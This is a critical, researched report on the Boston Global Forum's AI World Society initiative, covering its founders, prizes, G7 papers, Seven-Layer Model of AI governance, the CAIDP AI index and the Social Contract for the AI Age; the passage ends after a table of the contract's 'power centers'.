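# The Boston Global Forum and its AI World Society initiative

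## How the Forum began, who runs it and how it seeks influence

The Boston Global Forum is a small policy forum in Boston, Massachusetts. It invites academics, officials and former heads of government to conferences, many of them in Harvard University buildings, and publishes proposals on problems that cross borders. Its early subjects were working conditions in Asian factories and security in the Pacific. It took up cybersecurity in 2015, and since 2017 it has worked mainly on artificial intelligence, under the name AI World Society (AIWS). AIWS is more a label than an organisation, and the Forum has applied it to models of AI governance, draft agreements, awards, a planned city and, lately, schemes for digital finance.

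The Forum does not make laws or regulate anyone, so its proposals have an effect only if people in government or business take them up. The people around the Forum and the ways it reaches decision-makers therefore matter as much as its proposals.

### From VietNamNet to Harvard

Nguyen Anh Tuan, the Forum's chief executive, is a Vietnamese internet entrepreneur and publisher. He earned a mathematics degree at the University of Dalat, founded Vietnam's first internet service provider, VietNet, and in 1997 started VASC, a software and media company, according to *Nguyen Anh Tuan*, a profile from UC San Diego, where he was a visiting fellow for two weeks in 2011. The Vietnamese government put him on its list of ten outstanding young people in 1996.

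From 1997 to 2011, Nguyen Anh Tuan ran VietNamNet, one of Vietnam's leading online newspapers. In an early biography, *Nguyen Anh Tuan* (2014), the Boston Global Forum credits him with raising questions of political reform there and with a format called the Online Roundtable, in which readers joined live interviews with politicians, cultural figures and foreign dignitaries. The Forum's events follow a somewhat similar format, with a well-known guest, a panel, and a video or transcript posted online afterwards.

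Tuan came to Harvard in 2007 as a fellow of the Shorenstein Center, the Kennedy School's research centre on media and politics, where he studied the development of electronic media in Vietnam. He was an associate of the centre from February 2011 to July 2014 and sat on an advisory board of Harvard Business School from 2008 to 2016. In 2011 he spoke on democracy and digital technology at the annual conference of the Club de Madrid, an association of former presidents and prime ministers that later became the Forum's main partner on AI.

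The Forum was founded in December 2012, while Tuan was still at the Shorenstein Center. His co-founders were Michael Dukakis, a three-term governor of Massachusetts and the Democratic candidate for president in 1988, and two Harvard professors, Thomas Patterson and John Quelch. Accounts differ slightly on who took the lead. Boston Global Forum's *About* page describes Dukakis as the founder, joined by the other three, while the 2014 biography describes Tuan as co-founding it with Dukakis. NYU DRI's *Boston Global Forum* (2025), a short entry from New York University's Development Research Institute, just lists all four.

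### The Michael Dukakis Institute and the launch of AIWS

The Michael Dukakis Institute for Leadership and Innovation, a sister body of the Boston Global Forum, grew out of a fellowship. The Forum traces the Institute's informal start to 23 September 2015, when Dukakis gave a lecture at his home in Brookline to the first Michael Dukakis Leadership Fellows. The fellowships went to people who were becoming prominent in different fields. Polhemus (2016), in *Seny Kamara Has Been Chosen As A Boston Global Forum Dukakis Fellow*, reported four fellows for that year: a cryptographer at Brown University, a researcher in wireless networks, a specialist in international security and a photographer. The Institute officially launched on 9 September 2017 at Loeb House, a Harvard building in Cambridge.

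AIWS followed about ten weeks later, on 22 November 2017 according to its founders. *Nguyen Anh Tuan*, a biography on the website of the Wilson Center, a Washington research centre, gives the same month and names Tuan and Dukakis as founders. The Institute now describes its purpose as connecting political leaders, business leaders and thinkers to build AIWS, which it equates with an "Age of Global Enlightenment". In June 2018 Tuan, Dukakis, Patterson and Nazli Choucri, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), announced a first set of ideas on the use of AI in government. The Seven-Layer Model of AI governance dates from the same year. Vietnam's national television company named Tuan its Person of the Year for 2018 for this work. This was early recognition from outside the Forum, though it came from a broadcaster in Tuan's home country and not from a government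 acting on the ideas.

In practice the Forum and the Institute are hard to tell apart. Tuan directs the Institute and is chief executive of the Forum. The two organizations give joint awards, share press officers, and appear in each other's announcements as host or sponsor.

### Boards, speakers and rooms

On paper, a Board of Directors runs the Forum. A Board of Thinkers advises, helps choose a topic for the year and nominates Members, who are experts in their fields. An Executive Board supports operations, and outside experts can take part as Contributors. An Editorial Board of media and public relations professionals helps select the annual topic and decide whom to invite, in addition to its publicity work.

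Dukakis heads both the directors and the thinkers. Boston Global Forum's *Michael S. Dukakis*, its current page about him, mentions a book he published in 2026 and lists him as chairman of the Forum and chairman emeritus of the Institute. Tuan was editor-in-chief and chief executive in 2014 and is now co-founder, co-chair and chief executive. The working staff looks small. Press releases from 2020, 2021 and 2024 direct general enquiries to Tuan himself and name one or two press contacts, and a list of people at one conference includes a representative in Japan and an assistant.

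Only some of the people whose names give the Forum its standing hold or have held a post. Choucri, Patterson, the MIT computer scientist Alex Pentland and the psychiatrist David Silbersweig sit on the Institute's board. Joseph Nye, the Harvard scholar of international relations, served on the Board of Thinkers. Ramu Damodaran, who earlier appeared at Forum events for United Nations Academic Impact, was an Executive Board member by 2024.

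Many more people have given a talk or accepted a prize. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocols the internet runs on, has received two of the Forum's awards. John Cabot University's *JCU Institute of Future and Innovation Studies Joins High-Level Global AI Initiative* is an outside account of the Forum's symposium of 12 December 2021. The speakers included Shinzo Abe, a former prime minister of Japan, a former president of Croatia, a member of the European Parliament and an adviser to the European Commission. Speaking at the symposium did not commit them to the Forum's programme.

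The Forum has met at Loeb House, the Harvard Faculty Club and Harvard Business School, and two of its founders were Harvard professors. These ties do not make it a Harvard body or its prizes Harvard prizes, and Polhemus, writing for Brown's computer science department, called it an independent organisation. However, a John Cabot University headline called one of the prizes the "Harvard AIWS Award", and Venkataramani, in *Gurudev Sri Sri Ravi Shankar Receives 2025 World Leader for Peace and Security Award*, described the award's giver as "the Boston Global Forum (BGF), at Harvard University".

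The Forum mostly holds events and publishes text. In a typical year it holds several half-day conferences, often with an award ceremony, and until recently it also held a Global Cybersecurity Day on 12 December, which it created in 2015. It publishes speeches, reports, books by its own leaders and frequent news posts. Many of the posts are about its laureates' ordinary work. Under the heading *World Leaders in AIWS Award Updates*, for instance, the Forum reported that Sanae Takaichi, Japan's prime minister and a past recipient, had joined an online G7 meeting in March 2026, in which the Forum had no part.

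### Money

Little is public about who funds the Forum's work. On its About page, the Forum invites "lawful contributions from individuals and philanthropic foundations" but names no donor. It says that it fully funds the Dukakis fellowships. American charities generally file a yearly public return, Form 990, that lists their income, main expenses and officers' pay. Web searches found no such return for the Forum, but they did not cover the registers of the Internal Revenue Service or the states, so one may well exist.

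Partnership announcements don't clarify the Forum's finances either. Wilson Center's *Boston Global Forum and The Wahba Institute for Strategic Competition* (2024) describes an agreement to work together for a year on relations between the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. Tuan joined the steering committee of the Wilson Center's institute, and the institute's director joined the Forum's Board of Thinkers. The announcement mentions no money. Vietnamese companies have been visible in later projects, and the telecoms group VNPT was named in the title of a Forum roundtable at Harvard Business School in May 2026, but no figure for any company's contribution has come to light. Without accounts, outsiders can't tell how large the Forum is or whether its sponsors stand to gain from what it recommends.

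### Honouring leaders as a method

The Forum's writing about its prizes shows most clearly how it expects to bring about change. It honours a leader, who then joins a circle of laureates, scholars and students that it calls the "BGF–AIWS Family", and members of the circle are meant to carry its principles into government. Boston Global Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2025* (2025) includes a letter in which Dukakis and Tuan welcomed all past recipients as the heart of this family and set out a programme for the coming decade, from AI in public administration to standards for digital assets. A month earlier, Boston Global Forum's *Celebrating 10 Years of the World Leader for Peace and Security Award* (2025) had proposed an alliance of laureates to act as "moral compasses" on AI, disinformation, climate and conflict.

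Both texts are invitations, and neither contains a reply from Angela Merkel or Emmanuel Macron agreeing to do anything. A politician can also accept a prize without accepting the giver's agenda. The Forum seems to have recognized that it needed better evidence, since the same anniversary plan includes a yearly "Ethical Impact Dossier" that would document measurable results.

The Forum's two main prizes are the World Leader for Peace and Security Award, which dates from 2015, and the World Leader in AIWS Award, which dates from 2018.

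| Year | Peace and Security | AIWS |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Shinzo Abe, Japan; Angela Merkel, Germany | |
| 2016 | Ban Ki-moon, United Nations | |
| 2017 | Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia | |
| 2018 | Sauli Niinistö, Finland | Ángel Gurría, OECD |
| 2019 | Vaira Vīķe-Freiberga, Club de Madrid | Vint Cerf |
| 2020 | Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission | Judea Pearl, computer scientist |
| 2021 | Andreas Norlén, speaker of Sweden's parliament | Stavros Lambrinidis, EU ambassador to the US |
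| 2022 | Volodymyr Zelensky and the people of Ukraine | |
| 2023 | Mata Amritanandamayi (Amma), spiritual leader | Sanae Takaichi, Japan |
| 2024 | Emmanuel Macron, France | |
| 2025 | Sri Sri Ravi Shankar, spiritual leader | Audrey Tang, Taiwan |
| 2026 | The leaders of the United States and the American people | |

Amandeep Gill also received the AIWS award, while he was the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy. John Cabot University described the ceremony in an undated report, *Institute Director Francesco Lapenta Invited to Harvard AIWS Award*.

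The Forum's records of the prizes are slightly inconsistent. Abe's 2015 prize was originally a separate World Leader in Cybersecurity Award, which the Forum later included in the peace and security series. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Japanese Prime Minister to be honored* (2015) records a third laureate that year, Vietnam's prime minister Nguyen Tan Dung, but the Forum's later lists omit him. The anniversary list repeats Niinistö for 2021, although John Cabot University reported from the event that Norlén received the award.

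The rules for choosing winners are brief. In 2015 the Forum said that a committee of scholars and public officials chose them, guided by nominations from political, media, academic and civic leaders. On its current awards page, the Forum says that its directors, "distinguished contributors, and thinkers" choose the winners, and it asks for exemplary leadership without defining it. In March 2026 the Boston Global Forum (2026) described the peace prize as one for heads of state, heads of government and leaders of international organisations. But two of the previous three winners were spiritual teachers, and the 2026 prize went to a nation. Cerf and Jason Carter, a grandson of President Carter, were to receive it as symbolic representatives.

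### What the laureates did with the prize

If the method works, laureates should adopt some of the Forum's ideas in their own policies. Abe's case shows how hard this is to establish. In a 2020 letter, which appears in Boston Global Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2015*, the Forum thanked him for supporting its code of conduct for cyberspace and the proposals it had prepared for the G7 summit he hosted in 2016. But this is the Forum's description of his support. In his own message of December 2015, Abe listed what Japan had already done (a basic law in 2014 and a national strategy in September 2015) and only at the end called the Forum's efforts to raise awareness of cybersecurity reassuring. Dukakis cited the same law and strategy among his reasons for the prize. Abe kept up the connection and spoke at the 2021 symposium after he had left office.

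Lambrinidis came closer to taking up the Forum's language. Accepting his prize in April 2021, he called exploring a Social Contract for the AI Age, the Forum's main text of the previous year, "fundamental in international relations today". Boston Global Forum's *World Leader in AIWS Award 2021* (2021) contains the speech. Most of its passage on policy explains the AI regulation that the European Commission had just drafted, which Lambrinidis credited to years of analysis and consultation in Europe. His one friendly sentence to the hosts is some evidence that he had noticed their work, but very little evidence that it had changed his own.

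Macron, too, used the occasion to promote his own plans, ending his message with an invitation to the AI summit he was to host in Paris in February 2025. The message, which was read aloud at Loeb House in November 2024 and printed in Boston Global Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2024* (2024), also praised the Forum's "quest for the Enlightenment on a global scale".

The award certainly gains prestige from its winners. Announcements of later prizes cite Abe, Ban and von der Leyen as proof of its standing, and the press repeats the list. Some coverage of the 2025 award involved little checking. LatestLY's *Gurudev Sri Sri Ravi Shankar Honoured with 2025 World Leader for Peace* (2025), an agency report, cited a press release from the Art of Living, the winner's own organisation.

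### Von der Leyen and the transatlantic AI agreement

The best evidence that the awards can influence policy is the speech that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, gave by video from Brussels on 12 December 2020. She spoke about opaque algorithms, the need for human oversight, and the Digital Services Act, which the Commission was to present the following week. She then said that the EU "proposes to start work on a Transatlantic AI Agreement" (von der Leyen, 2020, *Speech by President von der Leyen*). The Michael Dukakis Institute's *President von der Leyen Calls for Transatlantic AI Agreement at Boston Global Forum* presented this as a proposal made to the Forum. Its readers could easily conclude that the Commission's president had chosen a Boston award ceremony to launch a new policy.

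The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief had already published the proposal for a transatlantic AI agreement on 2 December, ten days before von der Leyen's speech, in a plan for relations with the incoming Biden administration. The technology section of that plan, the European Commission's *A new EU-US agenda for global change* (2020), promises to "start work on a Transatlantic AI Agreement". Both texts give the agreement the same purpose, a "blueprint for regional and global standards aligned with our values". The speech also repeats the plan's next idea, a transatlantic dialogue on the responsibility of online platforms that could serve as a model for other democracies. Von der Leyen's main addition was to name the values as human rights, pluralism, inclusion and the protection of privacy. The Commission's passage on AI credits no outside body with the idea.

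The Forum knew of the plan beforehand. In its press release before the ceremony, reprinted in Boston Global Forum's *World Leader for Peace and Security Award 2020* (2020), Dukakis praised the new agenda for EU-US relations, and von der Leyen named an agreement on AI as one of its goals. So the Forum was rewarding her partly for a proposal she had already made. On the day of the ceremony, Dukakis carefully claimed agreement rather than authorship, saying the Forum was "at one with" her on the need for an international accord.

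The ceremony did bring the idea some attention. The European Commission's press release of 2 December, *EU-US* (2020), had given AI half a sentence and left out the agreement, so a journalist could have missed it. Global Government Forum's *European Commission woos US over AI agreement* (2020), a news report for civil servants published on 17 December, started from the award speech and did not mention the earlier document. It did report that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief who chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, had made similar comments in October. The idea was therefore already circulating on both sides of the Atlantic before the Boston ceremony.

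The Forum gained more from the exchange that day than the Commission did. At the same event, Choucri outlined plans for an international accord on AI to follow in 2021, which the Institute described as aligned with von der Leyen's vision. In February 2022 the Forum republished extracts from the speech in its *Treasure of AIWS City* (2022), presenting them as a treasure of its planned virtual city.

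## Papers for the G7 and the grading of governments

Each year from 2016 to 2018, the Forum addressed a paper of proposals to the summit of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. In 2019 and 2020, the Michael Dukakis Institute proposed ways of grading governments. The summit papers are fairly easy to compare with what the G7 leaders agreed to, because the G7 publishes those agreements.

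### The cyber code and Global Cybersecurity Day

The Forum's first proposal of this kind was a code of ethics for the internet. Dukakis, Nguyen and Patterson released a draft, *The Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC)*, in September 2015 and credited Tuan with the idea. *Ethics Code of Conduct for Cyber Peace and Security (ECCC) version 2.0*, by Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, gave separate duties to ordinary users, policymakers, engineers, companies and educators. Under this version, users should install updates and choose strong passwords, and companies should share information about threats. Educators should, among other things, create awards for people who make cyberspace safer, as the Forum already did.

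The Forum devised none of the sixteen norms in the code's part for policymakers. Twelve come from a 2015 report by the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts, a panel of officials from twenty countries, and four come from the G7. The code was therefore mostly a convenient collection of existing good practice, which made it better suited to classrooms than to negotiations. Its one reported use was in education. According to Boston Global Forum's *Dr. Carlos Torres* (2015), Torres was building the code into his UNESCO programme on global citizenship at the University of California, Los Angeles. But Torres sat on the Forum's Board of Thinkers and had helped to write the code, and Tuan chaired an advisory committee for the UNESCO programme.

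The Forum scheduled the code's announcement for the first Global Cybersecurity Day, its two-and-a-half-hour conference on 12 December 2015. The agenda in Boston Global Forum's *Global CyberSecurity Day in Harvard University Faculty Club, December 12* (2015) also included a statement from Ban Ki-moon, four awards and an online festival called "For a Clean and Pure Internet". Later conferences followed the Forum's changing interests. The 2018 theme was the use of AI against disinformation, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Highlights from The Global Cybersecurity Day 2018* (2018), and in 2020 the event moved online.

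### Three summits

The Forum launched its G7 Summit Initiative in January 2016, ahead of that year's summit in Ise-Shima, Japan. In February, Tuan asked John Savage, a computer scientist at Brown University, to draft an agenda. *John Savage's Recommendations For Securing Cyberspace Have Been Presented* (Polhemus, 2016) reports that the Forum discussed the proposals with representatives of the Japanese government by teleconference on 9 May. This gave the Forum direct contact with the summit's host, though only seventeen days before the leaders met.

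Savage, Dukakis and colleagues (2016), in *Securing Cyberspace and the G7 Agenda*, made six requests. They wanted the G7 to:

- promote existing UN and G20 rules of state conduct under the new name "Ise-Shima Norms";
- endorse efforts to improve behaviour online, including the Forum's own code;
- bring technology vendors into talks on norms;
- set up centres to reduce the risk of cyber conflict;
- encourage national security experts to publish their best defensive practices;
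- give academic and industry experts an equal place in making policy.

The leaders did issue a separate text on cyberspace, which called on all states to be guided by the UN experts' 2015 report and rejected the hacking of companies for commercial gain. The Forum had wanted both, but the G20, including every G7 member, had already agreed on them in November 2015. The sentence on commercial theft is almost identical in the two texts, and the G7 introduced it with the word "reaffirm". Savage and his co-authors had reprinted the G20 passage in an appendix. The G7 text reflects much less of the Forum's more distinctive requests. It contains no Ise-Shima Norms and does not mention the code. Instead of conflict-reduction centres, it has only a general promise of cooperation between national emergency response teams.

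The Boston Global Forum was fairly careful about claiming credit. Its article *G7 leaders approve historic cybersecurity agreement* (2016) counts the Forum among "a number of organizations" that had sent recommendations. It also calls the G7 text the first stand-alone international agreement on cybersecurity. ICT4Peace, a foundation that works on technology and conflict, instead treated the text as the latest in a line of summit statements going back to 2011. It also complained that the leaders had left out the goal of a peaceful cyberspace and had applied the norms only "during peacetime", a condition that the UN experts had not attached to protections for critical infrastructure.

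By December the Forum had a similar complaint. In *Preventing Cyber Conflict*, Cytryn, Choucri and colleagues (2016) regretted that the summit communiqué had no statement on cyber conflict, although the separate cyber text discussed armed attack and self-defence. They also urged states to follow "the G7 Ise-Shima norms". The G7 had adopted nothing under that name. The Forum had published the norms itself, as it explained in *Conference* (Boston Global Forum, 2016).

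For the 2017 summit at Taormina, Italy, the Forum proposed a new international institution, the "Taormina Commission". Its paper *Cyber Conflict and Fake News* (2017) warns that a commander who finds foreign software in a nuclear missile facility, and can't tell whether it is meant for spying or sabotage, might decide to "use it or lose it". The commission would identify types of national assets that no state should target in peacetime, promote a ban on planting software in them, and help countries trace attacks. A second plan, against fake news, called for pressure on social media platforms, support for reliable news organisations and joint condemnation by rival politicians.

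The leaders took up neither plan. In its communiqué, the G7 (2017) gave cyber attacks one paragraph, which promised more cooperation. It also endorsed a declaration by its foreign ministers on how states should behave in cyberspace, but it did not create a commission or mention fake news.

The Forum's 2018 summit paper was about AI and asked G7 leaders to sign an agreement that would prohibit autonomous AI weapons and require countries to develop AI only for peaceful purposes. The leaders met that June at Charlevoix in Canada, where they adopted a text on AI with other priorities and signed no weapons ban. Digital Watch's *G7 leaders agree on a common vision for the future of AI* lists commitments on "human-centric" AI, research, retraining and the labour market.

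### The Seven-Layer Model

Most of the 2018 paper was a general scheme for governing AI. Dukakis, Choucri and colleagues (2018), in *The AIWS 7-Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy*, began from the idea that AI systems form a society of their own. Any object with the characteristics of AI belongs to it and is an "AI citizen". The term gives such systems duties rather than rights, and there are four rules:

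1. An AI citizen must not put at risk the health, safety, dignity or freedom of any human.
2. It must not break the law or the social norms of the society where it operates.
3. Its design and performance must be transparent enough to reveal its behaviour and to ensure that it will not endanger humans or other AI citizens, or break laws and norms.
4. It must meet basic standards of auditability and undergo regular audits.

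These rules make up the first layer. The other six run from ethics to business.

| Layer | Subject | What the authors put in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charter | The four rules for AI citizens |
| 2 | Ethics | Honesty, openness, service to people, respect for dignity, privacy and nature, and tolerance, following UN and UNESCO codes |
| 3 | Standards | A committee to write standards for data, accountability and development |
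| 4 | Laws | Advice to political leaders on turning the first three layers into law |
| 5 | International conventions | Treaties to spread the norms, and the proposed G7 agreement |
| 6 | Public services and policymaking | AI that gives political leaders data and analysis |
| 7 | Business uses | Best practices, worked out with companies |

The design resembles the seven-layer model of computer networks, which also has an application layer at the top. In a network, each layer does a defined job for the one above it. The AIWS layers are much looser, since some are rules and others are tasks for a committee.

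Suppose a welfare agency uses a program to score benefit claims and send suspicious ones to an investigator. Any such program will sometimes flag an honest claimant, who may then go weeks without money. The first rule, read strictly, forbids the program altogether. A looser reading requires an acceptable error rate, which the authors don't give. The second rule can be tested as far as the law goes, since a court can decide whether the program discriminates, but the agency already had to obey the law. The authors don't say whether transparency means that the claimant, the caseworker or only an auditor must be able to understand a result.

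The audit rule comes closest to a new requirement that an outsider could check. A journalist could ask the agency for its last audit to confirm that one had been done. But the paper leaves what auditors should measure, and how often, to the future standards of Layer 3.

The agency would find little to act on beyond the first layer. Layer 2 includes respect for privacy, which might limit the records the program could search. It also requires that governments using AI "are themselves ethical", but nobody is named to judge that. Layers 3, 4 and 5 are work for a standards committee, legislators and diplomats. The program seems to belong in Layer 6, which covered transport, health care, education and justice in an earlier outline by the Michael Dukakis Institute. By April 2018 that layer had been rewritten around advice to politicians. One example given was SAM, a New Zealand project described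 as the world's first AI politician. Layer 7 would cover the company that built the program, but its best practices had yet to be written.

The authors called their model "aspirational and even idealistic", because societies disagree about goals, values and norms. This fairly answers critics who doubt that governments would ever agree to it, but it is a weaker answer to the objection that the model is vague, since an ideal can be both exact and hard to reach. The call for a weapons ban was idealistic too, but a government would have known roughly what it was giving up. In the model's favour, it appeared a year before the main intergovernmental principles on AI, and its call for regular audits was sensible.

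Dukakis and his co-authors promised to complete all seven layers by 20 February 2020. They then expected to apply the model through an AIWS International Court, an AIWS University and similar projects in health care and transport. Some work followed, and a Standards and Practice Committee existed by 2019. In October 2018, *Concepts of AIWS and AI-Government* (Dukakis, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) repeated the seven titles for a symposium in St Petersburg and added a plan for "AI-Government". The plan centred on a national data centre that would analyse "massive amounts of data" to guide public services and evaluate programmes and officials, while humans kept the final decisions. Such a centre would need the audits and privacy limits that the first two layers had left unfinished.

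No evidence has emerged that the layers were completed or that a court was set up. The authors also had not defined what completing a layer would mean, so they might have found it hard to tell whether they had met the deadline.

### The government index of 2019

One of the committee's tasks was to report on how well governments and companies respected codes of ethics. For governments, the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* proposed an AIWS Ethics and Practices Index with four categories. Transparency meant openness about data, algorithms and purposes. Regulation covered laws on the use of AI by agencies and private parties, including a ban on using it against political opponents. Promotion meant investing in beneficial AI and avoiding harmful kinds such as autonomous weapons and propaganda. Implementation meant enforcing those laws, respecting international law, and cooperating with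 universities, nonprofits and companies. The Institute looked at ten countries, the G7 members plus Russia, China and India.

The Institute planned to assess each government "by the standards of the moment" and to expect more as governments gained experience. This was reasonable in 2019, when most of them had barely started on AI law, but it makes an index's scores hard to compare from year to year. A government could pass a good law and still score lower than the year before, and readers would not know whether it had got worse or the Institute had become stricter. The Institute's short paragraph on method gave no scale or weights to help them tell.

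The Michael Dukakis Institute intended to publish the index at Harvard on 25 April 2019 and to offer it to the leaders of the G7, of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich democracies) and of countries with more than 80 million people. No scores for the ten governments have been found, and some indirect evidence suggests that the Institute never produced any. In December 2020 Dukakis introduced a different index as "the first methodology to evaluate and rank the AI policies of national governments". He is unlikely to have written that if his own institute had ranked ten of them the year before.

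### CAIDP and the AI Social Contract Index

Marc Rotenberg, a privacy lawyer who had led the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, produced the later index. He had spoken at one of the Forum's AI conferences in 2018 and, according to Boston Global Forum's *Marc Rotenberg will join the Global Cybersecurity Day Symposium December 12, 2019* (2019), sat on the AIWS Standards and Practice Committee. On 1 July 2020 the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020) announced that he was joining it to launch a centre whose work would include assessing what countries were doing about AI. This became the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP).

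The Center for AI and Digital Policy published *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, subtitled *The AI Social Contract Index*, in December 2020. It contained reports on the 25 largest economies and five other countries that the team considered influential (Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore). The Forum advertised a "year-long assessment", but the centre was five months old, and Rotenberg wrote that a team of volunteers had put the report together in a few months.

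The researchers asked twelve questions about each country. Two were about the OECD's AI principles of 2019, which the G20 had also adopted: had the country endorsed them, and was it carrying them out? Two more asked the same about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The others covered:

- public participation in AI policy;
- public access to policy documents;
- independent oversight;
- goals such as fairness and accountability in the national strategy;
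- a legal right to learn the logic behind an automated decision;
- support for the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 civil society text that rejects practices such as the scoring of citizens;
- support for the Forum's own Social Contract;
- sponsorship of two resolutions by the world's data protection authorities.

A "yes" earned one point, a "partly" half a point, and a "no" or "unclear" nothing. All questions had equal weight, so the maximum was 12.

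Germany came first with 10.5, followed by Canada with 9.5 and France, Italy and Spain with 9 each. The United States scored 7.5 and China 5. Rwanda and Thailand scored 3.5 each, and Kazakhstan was last with 2.5. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's note on the release, *CAIDP Publishes “Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values”*, Rotenberg attributed Germany's place to its public participation, strong data protection, several independent agencies and leadership within the European Union.

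This was a real advance on the 2019 proposal because CAIDP printed every answer, so readers could check the totals. The ranking list contains four errors. It gives Italy and Poland half a point too few each, Turkey half a point too many, and Russia 5 points when its answers add up to 6. Only the Russian error changed a country's place in the five tiers into which CAIDP sorted the results. It put Russia in the fourth tier, while Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, with 6 points each, were in the third.

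The choice of questions matters more. Every country but Kazakhstan got half a point for carrying out the OECD principles, and every country but Saudi Arabia got a full point for endorsing the Universal Declaration, so these two questions barely distinguished between countries. Governments had no formal way to endorse the Social Contract, which was only a few months old, and none received a "yes" on that question. Ten received half a point because their policies seemed similar to the text. Saudi Arabia was one of the ten, while Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States got no points, which makes it hard to believe that the question measured closeness to a contract for democratic societies. The question also made one twelfth of the grade depend on agreement with a text by the index's own sponsor.

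CAIDP's team counted "hundreds of frameworks for ethical AI" and concluded in the report that only the OECD and G20 principles had significantly shaped what national governments did. This finding was awkward for the report's sponsor because it came from within the Michael Dukakis Institute and implied that the Seven-Layer Model had not significantly influenced governments. The team's reading list included two well-known inventories of AI principles, a 2019 survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena and a sourcebook by Roger Clarke. It is not clear whether either inventory lists the AIWS model, and a listing would show only that the compiler had come across it.

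### After the separation

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) soon left the Institute. It is now an independent nonprofit, incorporated in Washington, with tax-exempt status since 20 December 2021. Neither side seems to have explained the separation publicly. CAIDP's current About page lists a board that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Anu Bradford, and donors such as the Omidyar Network and Craig Newmark Philanthropies. The page mentions neither the Forum nor the Institute. CAIDP's goals include promoting the Universal Guidelines and monitoring the OECD principles and UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, but they do not mention the Social Contract.

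The index has grown a great deal, and its 2025 edition had reports on 80 countries, according to *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (2025) by Yoder and Randolph, who both work on the index at CAIDP. Canada, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain led the ranking. The index's name no longer included "Social Contract", and Yoder and Randolph described the Universal Guidelines, the OECD principles and the UNESCO recommendation as prominent frameworks in the evaluation.

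The Forum and the Institute deserve credit for the project's start, though Rotenberg might well have built something similar elsewhere. Tuan recruited Rotenberg when Rotenberg, by his own account, was unsure what would come next. The Institute housed the project, and the Forum presented the first edition at the ceremony for von der Leyen, where it could expect attention.

They contributed much less to the method. In his preface, Rotenberg traced it to *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey that he and other privacy advocates published between the 1990s and 2006 and that grew from a stapled handout to more than 1,100 pages. The expansion from 30 countries to 80 came mostly after CAIDP had its own board and donors. Several of the 2020 volunteers stayed with CAIDP, including Merve Hickok, who is now its president.

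## The Social Contract for the AI Age and the proposed international accord

The Social Contract that gave CAIDP's first index its name is much broader than the Seven-Layer Model. It covers AI, taxes, trade and internet access, and it assigns duties to citizens and companies as well as governments. The Forum spent about a year drafting it and has promoted it ever since.

### A year of drafting

In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement, often imagined, by which people accept common rules in return for the benefits of living together. The Forum applied the idea to AI in October 2019. Choucri (2020) dates its introduction to a conference in Riga on 12 October. On 21 October in Madrid, Nguyen and Pentland (2019) presented it to the Club de Madrid in *AI World Society Social Contract 2020 as Framework for Peace and Security*.

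Version 1.0, *A New Social Contract in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choucri, Dukakis and colleagues, 2020), followed on 5 May 2020. It had seven authors, most of them on the boards of the Forum or the Institute. The final text, AI World Society's *Social Contract for the AI Age* (2020), came out on 9 September with ten signatories. Six had co-written Version 1.0: Dukakis, Tuan, Choucri, Patterson, Pentland and Silbersweig. The other four were Vīķe-Freiberga, Cerf, Rotenberg and Zlatko Lagumdžija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina. The Forum got laureates, Vīķe-Freiberga and Cerf, to endorse its ideas, but none of the ten signed on behalf of a government.

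The biggest political change between the versions was to the proposed Democratic Alliance for Digital Governance. Version 1.0 names eight countries that should join first: the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, India, Australia and Japan. The final text names none. It also adds principles on transparency, community control of data and data literacy, a right to a fair trial, and support for data cooperatives, in which people voluntarily pool their personal data for a common purpose. It introduces AIWS City, a virtual city run on the contract's rules.

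Choucri's essay, which falls between the two versions, proposed that the UN create and manage a universal digital currency. The essay was plainly unfinished, since one clause describes people's rights as "enhanced (?)" by AI. The final text omits the currency, but the proposal returned later that year when The Riga Conference (2020) published a policy brief by Choucri, Tuan and Rotenberg. Three of the ten signatories were therefore already promoting a slightly different contract from the one they had signed.

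A week after the final text appeared, the Club de Madrid and the Forum discussed it at a three-day online "policy lab". Their report, *Transatlantic Approaches on Digital Governance* (2020), commits the Club to "support and advance" the contract. This is the strongest endorsement the contract has received from another organisation, but the Club's members are former leaders. Serving officials also spoke, including a Spanish secretary of state and a German cyber policy director. According to the report's summaries, they described their own governments' plans and did not endorse the contract.

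### Principles, duties and enforcement

The contract has six principles:

1. AI must respect human rights, including dignity, privacy and the rule of law.
2. People should judge AI systems from the point of view of everyone affected, both individuals and society as a whole.
3. The contract should lead to fair and sustainable development and a "people-centered economy".
4. It should be transparent and accountable, and policy should rest on trustworthy data such as the UN's development statistics.
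5. Communities must control their data.
6. Everyone needs data literacy and access to reliable information.

The authors then divide rights and duties among five "power centers", whose power the contract is meant to balance.

| Power center | Main rights and duties |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Rights to privacy, control of their data, an open internet, education, political participation and a fair trial; duties to pay taxes, supply census-type information, and avoid hacking, disinformation and online hate |
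| Governments | Use AI in ways that outsiders can audit, pass laws so that AI benefits society, provide a safety net, and reward citizens who use AI for good |
| Businesses | Allow independent audits, follow common standards and data ownership rules or face penalties, and use AI to share wealth |
| Civil society | Watch governments and firms, help to write the rules, and support data cooperatives |
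| AI assistants | Help users to serve society, and take part in "mutual support and supervision" with the other power centers |

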